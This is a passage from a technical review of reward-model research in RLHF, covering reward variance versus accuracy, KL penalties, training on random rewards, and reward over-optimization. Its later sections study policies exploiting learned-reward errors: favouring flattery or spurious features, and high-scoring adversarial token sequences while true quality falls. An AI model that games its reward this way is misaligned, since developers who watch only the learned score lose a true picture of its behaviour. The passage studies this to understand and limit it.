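The result limits how fast training can be, but it doesn't guarantee that high variance makes training fast. *MMR1* (2025) shows that for REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm, the expected improvement is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. That improvement is in the reward used for training, and it raises the true reward only if the two rewards agree well enough.

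In a second theorem, Razin and colleagues construct two reward models for any starting tabular policy. The first is perfectly accurate but gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write, so training with it can take arbitrarily long to produce a given gain in true reward. The second gives one good answer a much higher score than the rest and ranks almost all the others wrongly. With n possible answers, its accuracy is at most 2/n, the share of pairs that include the good answer. For 1,000 answers, that is 0.2%. Training with it still produces the same gain in a time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting policy's probability of giving the good answer.

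These are extreme cases, and the theorem doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training. The problem is specific to policy gradient methods. In best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a supervised fine-tuned version of Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Collecting human judgements of every policy would have been expensive, so they treated the scores of ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, as the true reward. They used 80% of the prompts in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, to train reward models and the rest to train policies.

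The researchers varied the source of the answers in the comparisons to get reward models with different properties. One training set had only on-policy pairs, meaning that the starting policy had written the answers. Another had only off-policy pairs, with answers from the other models whose answers are in UltraFeedback. Three more sets mixed the two, and ArmoRM supplied the preferences in every case. They made a sixth reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had low variance. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

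| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
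| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They trained a policy on each reward with RLOO, a policy gradient method that needs less computing power than PPO. Each run made six passes through the prompts (epochs) and was repeated three times. The perfectly accurate model with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward. This fits the theory, because the true reward had a lower variance than any of the five learned ones.

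After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy had a correlation of −0.28 when measured on the policy's answers and −0.51 on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The reward model needs variance for training to change the policy, and accuracy for that change to be an improvement.

The negative correlations call for caution because they come from only six reward models, one of which, the compressed model, was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Among the five learned models, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rise together, so they can't show which of the two matters more. The case that accuracy isn't enough therefore rests mostly on the compressed model. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between accuracy and improvement depends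 on which reward models are compared.

Chen and colleagues' earlier results partly support this. The reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable scores than the most accurate one on relevance and completeness, but less variable scores on factuality.

Another limit is that the theorem comparing accurate and inaccurate reward models assumes a tabular policy, and all the theory assumes exact gradients. The experiments use the score from a model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, so they show that a policy can score well on ArmoRM without an accurate copy of it, but not that it can satisfy people. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on. With a learned reward, the true reward levels off sooner than when the policy trains on the true reward directly, and it may then decline. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward while moving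 less from the reference model.

### Errors that help

Variance summarizes the spread of the scores in one number, but the effect of an error also depends on which answer receives the wrong score. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort errors by their effect on policy gradient training. An error on an answer that the policy almost never gives has little effect, because the answer's probability multiplies its influence. An error is also usually harmless if the answer's score stays below the policy's average, since training will then push the answer down anyway. (The exception is when the answer is really the best one.)

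Some reward model errors speed up training, because accurate rewards can slow it down. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and the policy gives it 1% of the time. A mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The policy's average reward is −0.44, so both of the better answers score above average. But in a tabular policy, the mediocre answer's logit, the number that controls its probability, rises about 26 times as fast as the best answer's because the policy gives the mediocre answer so much more often. The mediocre answer soon dominates. The average reward is then close to 0.8, the best answer has become rarer, and training almost stops.

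If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer scores above average, and training moves towards it from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large when the best answer is rare enough. The same mechanism makes some smaller errors harmful. A bad answer that the policy often gives can slow training if it gets a middling score, even when the best answer scores higher.

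One experiment used the language model Qwen3-1.7B and prompts with two constraints that a program could check. When the model already satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach it both. In other cases, half credit worked better.

Beneficial errors may explain some of the success of inaccurate reward models, but nobody has shown that human raters tend to make them. To make them, raters would have to underrate mediocre answers that the policy gives often while still recognising the best ones.

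### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

During policy optimization, the reward model scores only what the policy writes. A fixed benchmark usually contains answers from other models, which may be much easier to rank. In the Pythia experiment, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback answers was the most accurate of the five learned models on that dataset, at 76.2%, but its accuracy on the policy's answers was only 58.7%. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this combination trained policies poorly and tended to raise the learned reward but not the true one.

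The best reward model can therefore differ from one policy to another. Razin and colleagues give a simple example with two equally good answers and two reward models. The first model gives a high score only to the first answer, and the second only to the second answer. A policy that never writes the first answer learns almost nothing from the first model, but may learn quickly from the second.

In experiments with four publicly available reward models and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families, there was also no single reward model that gave the largest true gain for every policy. The reward model with the lowest score on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark, had the highest reward variance for every policy. It raised the learned reward the most, but it was too inaccurate to raise the true reward the most.

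### What reward-model benchmarks predict

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of reward models' benchmark scores with their later results. In most of this benchmark, a reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The researchers used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between benchmark score and performance on these tests was 0.87.

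The benchmark predicted the results of training much less well. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that averaged 54.1 on their nine tests.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 9 from the policy's own model line, trained on similar prompts | 50–69 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 from the same line, trained on flipped preferences | 6–42 | 38.0–56.4 |
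| 2 from the same line, trained on different prompts | 66–67 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69–73 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first group, a 19-point gap between reward models' benchmark scores had almost no effect on the policy. The reward model that scored 50 produced a policy averaging 60.2, while the one that scored 69 produced a policy averaging 59.8. This is some of the most direct evidence that a reward model can make many mistakes and still train a good policy. The results are for the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, so they don't show what would have happened with longer training.

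The three reward models built from Llama had the highest benchmark scores and gave the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but they barely improved the policy in PPO. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu model share the same pre-trained base, so the difference between them arose in post-training. Low reward variance on the Tulu model's answers is one possible explanation, but Malik and colleagues did not test it. They advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train a reward model from their own model, instead of using the finished one.

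Later studies also found that a reward model's accuracy only weakly predicts how much the policy improves. Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models with 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. They also tested an adjusted accuracy, which ignores a misranked pair if the worse answer scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gain less well than accuracy on the training prompts did.

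*R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. Their accuracy on one benchmark correlated at only 0.37 with the policy's performance after RLHF, but nearly all of them scored between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range would weaken almost any correlation. When a correct choice counted only if the reasoning was also sound, the correlation was 0.95, which suggests that some reward models choose the right answer for reasons that fail on new answers. The comparison included the paper's own models, so it needs independent confirmation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, also claims a much higher correlation than other benchmarks with both best-of-N and PPO results.

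Low variance is also a problem when language models act as judges. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on science questions with GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt. A judge with 8 billion parameters was accurate on a fixed test set but gave nearly identical scores to all four answers in each group examined. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters gave more varied scores and trained the best policy in the comparison. The paper examined only eight groups per judge, all from step 800 of training. By then, the policy trained with the larger judge might already have learned to write answers that this judge scored near the maximum. If so, training partly caused the low variance.

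## How the starting model and the KL penalty limit the damage

A reward model's mistake about an answer does no harm until the policy starts giving that answer. How often the policy gives it depends on the reward model's score, the reference model, and β, the weight of the KL penalty. This is a second reason an inaccurate reward model can still improve a language model.

### The solution of the penalized objective

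Write r̂ for the learned reward and r for the true one. For a single prompt, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r̂(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · e^(r̂(y)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r̂(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

E_π[r̂] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula as the standard solution for RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward.

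Under the KL penalty, an answer that the reference model never gives stays at probability zero, whatever its score. If the scores for a prompt's answers span a range R, no answer can become more than e^(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model, where β is the weight of the penalty. For a range of 3, this limit is about 20 at β = 1 and about 163,000 at β = 0.25.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves that if the learned reward is exactly right, the average quality of answers cannot fall at any positive β. A weak penalty is therefore dangerous only because the learned reward contains errors.

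### A wrong score on a rare answer

Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −5. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a 3, so it ranks the worst answer first.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average learned reward | Average true reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0 |
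| β = 1 | 26.6% | 72.3% | 1.1% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| β = 0.5 | 10.9% | 80.3% | 8.8% | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.3% | 14.3% | 85.4% | 2.71 | −4.13 | 5.57 |

At β = 1 the policy gives C ten times as often as before, but still only about 1% of the time. The shift from A to B raises the average true reward by far more than the extra C responses lower it. As β falls further, the average true reward peaks at about β = 0.9 and drops below its starting value at about 0.55. The learned reward rises all the way down the table, so a developer who watched only that number would think the policy was steadily improving.

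Rarity gives only limited protection. C overtakes B when β falls to about 0.32, and if C were a thousand times rarer, it would overtake B at about 0.15, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the probability. Any particular long answer is also extremely rare, so the risk depends on the total probability of all the answers that share a fault. A reward model that overrates flattery in general is therefore more dangerous than one that overrates a single odd sentence.

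Gans describes this second kind of error by splitting the learned reward into true quality and a spurious feature that raters happened to reward. The policy's odds then contain a separate exponential factor for each part. As β shrinks, the factor for the spurious feature can determine which answers the policy gives. He recommends that developers who are unsure of their reward use a stronger penalty, or leave the language model unchanged and choose among its answers when a user asks a question.

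This alternative, best-of-N sampling, works very well in the example. With 16 answers, C appears and is chosen 1.6% of the time. B is chosen almost all the rest of the time, and the average true reward is 0.90, higher than any value of β can achieve. Choosing from N answers can make an answer at most N times as likely, whereas the exponential factor can increase its probability by much more. With 500 answers, C would be chosen 39% of the time and the average would fall to −1.4. The drawback of using 16 answers is that the model must write all 16 for every one the user sees.

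### A bound on the error

The example has one rare mistake, but a similar limit applies to any reward model whose errors are bounded. Let e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) be the error on an answer, and suppose it always lies between −M and M. Then

|E_π[e] − E_ref[e]| ≤ M · Σ |π(y) − π_ref(y)| ≤ M · √(2 · KL(π ‖ π_ref)).

The first step says that the average error can change only as far as probability moves between answers. The second is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits this movement in terms of the KL divergence. The true reward therefore rises by at least the gain in learned reward minus M√(2KL). (Errors that are rare but have no maximum size escape this bound.)

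The errors for the three answers are 0, 0 and 8. Subtracting 4 from every score changes no policy and shifts the errors to −4, −4 and 4, so M is 4. At β = 1, the bound on the growth in average error is 2.0, and the actual growth is 0.08. At β = 0.25, the bound is 13.4, which is useless because the average of errors between −4 and 4 can't grow by more than 8.

In general the bound stops being informative once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). This is a small distance for a language model, because the divergence over a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token. A 500-token answer reaches 2 nats if the policy differs from the reference model by an average of 0.004 nats per token.

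Taken alone, then, the bound is a weak promise. A sharper calculation explains why early gains are likely. As the penalty weakens, the exact solution changes so that

d E_π[r] / d(1/β) = Cov_π(r, r̂).

The true reward rises as long as it is positively correlated with the learned reward across the answers the policy currently gives. At the start of training, these are the reference model's answers. The correlation across them must be positive if the standard deviation of the errors is smaller than that of the scores. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.25 for the errors and 0.51 for the scores. The first figure is small even though one answer has an error of 8, because that answer hardly ever appears.

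This is a mild condition, and InstructGPT's reward model had a good chance of meeting it because most of its training comparisons were between answers from the supervised models. But the condition only covers the first steps. As the policy changes, the covariance starts to depend on other answers, which may have been rare or absent in the reward model's training data. In the example, the covariance turns negative at a β of about 0.9, when C still makes up only about 1.4% of the answers. The developer could not have predicted this from the reward model's accuracy on the original answers.

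### What pre-training supplies

If training with a KL penalty reweights answers that the reference model can already give, most of the final model's ability must come from earlier stages. Many researchers hold this view of fine-tuning in general. In 2023, researchers at Meta and several universities found evidence for it by fine-tuning LIMA, a language model with 65 billion parameters, on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without RLHF. Human judges found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. A thousand examples can hardly teach a model much about the world, but they can train it to produce one of the many kinds of text it has already learned to imitate.

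If fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the model already has, a poor training signal might be enough. Researchers tested an extreme version of this idea in 2025.

### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's open model for mathematics. They used GRPO, the policy gradient method that compares several answers to each question. Normally a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The researchers replaced this rule with worse ones and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Before this training, the model's accuracy was 49.4%.

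| What earned a reward | Gain after training, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the starting model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Models from two other families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, generally showed little change or got worse when trained with random or wrong rewards, though correct rewards still helped OLMo 2. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after all these models' training data ended, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score changed by between -0.4 and +4.5 points with the inferior rewards, and correct rewards clearly did better.

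The results of rewarding wrong answers are easier to explain than the results of rewarding answers by coin flip. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right one, so training rewarded reasoning that was mostly sound. An answer also had to be complete and readable before the program could match it to anything.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and made up the output, since it had no way to run the code. Surprisingly, the model was still right more often with code (60.9%) than without (28.0%). (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0% for accuracy without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Averaged over the different rewards, problems on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of its improvement.

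Two further tests suggest that writing code contributed to the gains. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, but the same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When the researchers withheld rewards from any answer containing code, rewarding the required format no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rewarding wrong answers still helped, so code can't be the whole explanation.

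A coin flip contains no information about code either, so something else must favour code. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues name clipping, a rule that GRPO shares with PPO, as the mechanism. Once training has raised a token's probability by a set fraction, often 20%, clipping removes the incentive to raise it further in that round. A token with a probability of 50% reaches the limit at 60%. For a token at 85%, the limit would be 102%, so it never applies. Random pushes up and down would otherwise cancel on average, but this asymmetry favours what the model already tends to do. Without clipping, the researchers did not reproduce the gain in 650 steps, although some runs improved by luck and others got worse. They also warn in the revision that such gains need not be real improvements in capability.

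### Had the model seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, propose another explanation, that random rewards might simply have helped Qwen recite what it had memorized. They asked models to continue each MATH-500 problem from its first 60%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model could complete any of the problems in LiveMathBench, a newer set. MATH-500 had evidently leaked into Qwen's pre-training data.

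To rule this out, they generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and repeated the training. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined the model.

This is strong evidence that leakage inflated the original scores, but weaker evidence that leakage explains all of them, because the new task differs in other ways. Its answers often have many decimal places, and the researchers gave partial credit for near misses because the model almost never got an answer exactly right. A habit that helps with competition problems may be useless on this task, so random rewards could fail here even if they had brought out a real skill on competition problems.

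The starting score is also in doubt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better without the official chat template, the fixed text that developers wrap around a question. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to that level. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao's team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object similarly to several papers on reinforcement learning, including the one by Shao's team, arguing that if training has improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained one with a good prompt.

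### Later replies

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations. They derive a limit on the effect of clipping and conclude that the effect is too small to teach the model anything, although clipping does make the model's answers less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen reasoning model, which leakage into Qwen2.5-Math can't explain. They argue that random rewards do less harm to a stronger model because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that such training switches Qwen from general reasoning to retrieving memorized answers.

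In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues trained intermediate versions of one model, OLMo 2 7B, on school-level arithmetic problems. The versions, published by the Allen Institute for AI, come from pre-training and from mid-training, a later stage with more selective and task-focused data. The problems were newly generated, so the model could not have memorized the answers beforehand.

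Neither correct nor random rewards helped versions of the model from early in pre-training. The version from the end of pre-training solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised that score by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. A version from shortly after mid-training began solved 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Four of its eight runs with random rewards reached between 59% and 77.5%, and the others gained far less. Across 12 versions from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10.

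The researchers tested whether the quality of the sampled answers explained the difference by training two versions of the model, one from just before the start of mid-training and one from just after, on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the answers came from the later version, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the answers came from the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 and the earlier one gained 0.6. Since both versions received the same lucky rewards, Chen and colleagues' account can't explain the gap between them.

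In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs, provided the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Such prompts could not teach the model anything about arithmetic, so training must have changed how it used its existing knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that the change may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of producing answers.

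These results show that random rewards can help without leaked answers, at least on simple problems. But whether a given run improves seems to depend on chance, and picking the best run requires a test with correct answers, which random rewards were supposed to make unnecessary. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic scoring, describes the cause of the improvement as unresolved, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules.

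### What carries over to human feedback

All these experiments used mathematics problems that a program can check, with no raters and no fitted reward model. Random rewards also differ from human bias because they favour no particular kind of answer on average, while a reward model that overrates flattery pushes the policy towards flattery at every step.

In the closest comparison with preference rewards, Malik and colleagues ran PPO with reward models trained on flipped preferences. The training left the policy anywhere from slightly better to much worse. So a wrong preference signal did not reliably bring out hidden ability in that model.

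An improvement after RLHF does not by itself show that the reward model measured what people want. Part of it may come from a tidier format, a more consistent style or a behavior the model already had. To find out how much, a developer would need to train the same model on random scores as a control and repeat the experiment with more than one model family. The InstructGPT results did not include such a control, although they showed that training on human comparisons improved on supervised fine-tuning.

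The experiments also support the idea that the outcome depends largely on the starting model. The same reward helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B and harmed Llama because it strengthened different existing behaviors in each. This is encouraging for RLHF, because a reference model that already behaves like an assistant can produce many good answers, and a rough reward signal may be enough to make them more common.

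### Weak penalties and training without one

The penalty in real systems can be much weaker than in the three-answer example. InstructGPT's coefficient was 0.02, so the penalty for moving 50 nats from the reference model equals only one point of learned reward. This allows the policy to move far beyond the 2 nats at which the error bound stops helping. With a coefficient this small, stopping training early probably did as much as the penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point.

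Some recent training methods omit the KL penalty. DAPO, a 2025 method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training reasoning models, drops it on the grounds that these models have to move a long way from their starting point. The training objective that Chen and colleagues analyse also has clipping but no KL term, while the one that Wu and colleagues use has both.

Clipping can't replace the KL penalty because it compares the policy with its own recent version instead of the reference model, so small steps can add up. If a token's probability grows by 20% in each of ten rounds, the token ends up about six times as likely as it was at the start.

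Wu and colleagues measured how much training changed the answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B using ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. On MATH-500, answers from before and after training overlapped by 0.56 with correct rewards and 0.60 with random ones, compared with 0.19 and 0.25 on the new ten-step arithmetic problems. The KL divergence per token was also lower on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues see the smaller change on MATH-500 as a sign of memorization, since a model that recites memorized answers has little to change. On both sets, correct rewards changed the answers more than random ones did, which suggests that correct rewards taught the model something new.

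Dropping the KL penalty is reasonable when a program checks the answers, because a correct checker remains correct however far the policy moves from the starting model. A reward model fitted to human comparisons, however, is reliable only near the answers that raters saw. Without the penalty, only the length of training limits how far the policy moves from those answers.

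## When further optimization makes answers worse

When developers train a policy on a learned reward, that reward usually rises throughout training. The true reward also rises at first, then levels off and often falls. Researchers call training past that peak over-optimization. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target.

### How the true reward rises and falls

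Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tracked the true reward by using a reward model in place of people, as in the Pythia experiment. They used an InstructGPT reward model with six billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO without a KL penalty.

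They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-N sampling, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. Two formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

best-of-N sampling: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. A larger a increases the early gains, and a larger b makes the decline come sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. The second formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

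The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N sampling and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. It falls back to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-N sampling and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. PPO moved the policy much further than best-of-N sampling did for the same gain, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other.

Larger reward models postponed the peak. In reinforcement learning, *a* was nearly the same for every size, while *b* fell smoothly as the reward model grew. If *a* is 1, for example, lowering *b* from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the gain at the peak from 1.36 to 1.79.

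More data helped too, though a and b followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. Policy size had less effect on the peak. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

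Over-optimization also occurs with DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the formula, so the results don't show that the formula's logarithmic term is needed. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but didn't remove the over-optimization.

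### What more comparisons buy

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measures more precisely how the amount of preference data affects reward optimization. The study used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the larger model's preferences. It increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, then measured the best gain each trained model could achieve on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each.

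Their theory treats the true rewards of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy can do no better than find the best of these, and the best of n normal draws lies roughly σ√(2 log n) above the average. The limit from K reflects how much a policy can favour good answers without moving further from the reference model.

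Extra comparisons therefore help, but each further gain requires more of them. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons nearly doubles log M, so its square root rises by only 40%. The formula also suggests that the divergence a developer allows should grow with log M, by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in comparisons.

The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gains with noise-free labels, and about 95% to 96% when random noise had changed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, log M itself fitted about equally well, so the exact curve is uncertain. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the exact KL-penalized solution. They did not train a policy or use human labels.

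### Why the curve turns

In the proofs by Aouad and colleagues, gains from further optimization level off but never become losses, because they assume an ideal reward model that scores each answer at its expected quality given the data. A real reward model can score answers less accurately, so further optimization can make answers worse.

Selecting the highest-scoring answers is one cause of disappointment. If the learned reward is the true reward plus noise, these answers tend to have errors in their favor as well as high quality. Suppose quality and noise are independent, and each is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring answer out of 1,000 then has an average learned reward of about 4.6 but an average true reward of about 2.3, so the developer gets half the expected gain.

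This effect can't explain a decline, because with independent normal noise a higher score still means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. A feature that correlated with quality in that data may no longer do so, or may become harmful, when optimization pushes it to extremes.

Suppose a reward model scores answers by how detailed they are. The level of detail z in the reference model's answers follows a standard normal distribution. The learned reward is z and the true reward is z − 0.1z², so more detail helps until z reaches 5 and hurts after that. The reference model writes an answer with z above 5 about once in 3.5 million attempts. With a KL penalty of weight β, the exact solution is the same bell curve centred at 1/β.

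| β | Gain in learned reward | Gain in true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.08 | 12.5 | −3.1 | 78 |

In terms of d, the gain in true reward is d · (1.41 − 0.2d), which has the same form as the best-of-N formula. The reward model stays the same as β falls, but the policy reaches answers for which more detail is worse.

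An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because on pairs of answers from the reference model, this reward model picks the wrong one less than once in a trillion comparisons. Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). When the data cover every possible answer, a low enough average error guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed level of error, there are data distributions for which a reward model with that error can still lead to a bad policy. Similar problems remain when training penalizes distance from the reference model.

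### When a small divergence gives no protection

In the example about detail, the policy lost its gains only after moving 50 nats from the reference model. A policy can go wrong much closer to the reference model if some errors are extremely large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In that paper, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

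Suppose a policy usually answers as the reference model does, but with probability 10/t gives an answer whose error is above t. These answers add at least 10 to the average learned reward, since 10/t times t is 10. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model depends on how rarely the reference model gives such answers. The table compares a heavy tail, where the reference model gives them with probability 1/t³, with a light tail, where that probability is e^(−t).

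| Error threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL with heavy tail (nats) | KL with light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same increase with almost no divergence by giving more extreme answers less often. Replacing 10 with any larger number gives the same result, so the learned reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with so little divergence can't change it much, however large the learned reward becomes.

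If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the exact KL-penalized solution achieves higher and higher true quality as the penalty weakens.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for the Llama texts and the Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were light-tailed too.

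They also searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. The best one they found was so unlikely under the Llama model that producing it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence from that model by more than 13 nats, while raising the average learned reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find worse cases. They also measured the scores rather than the errors in them, although light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely.

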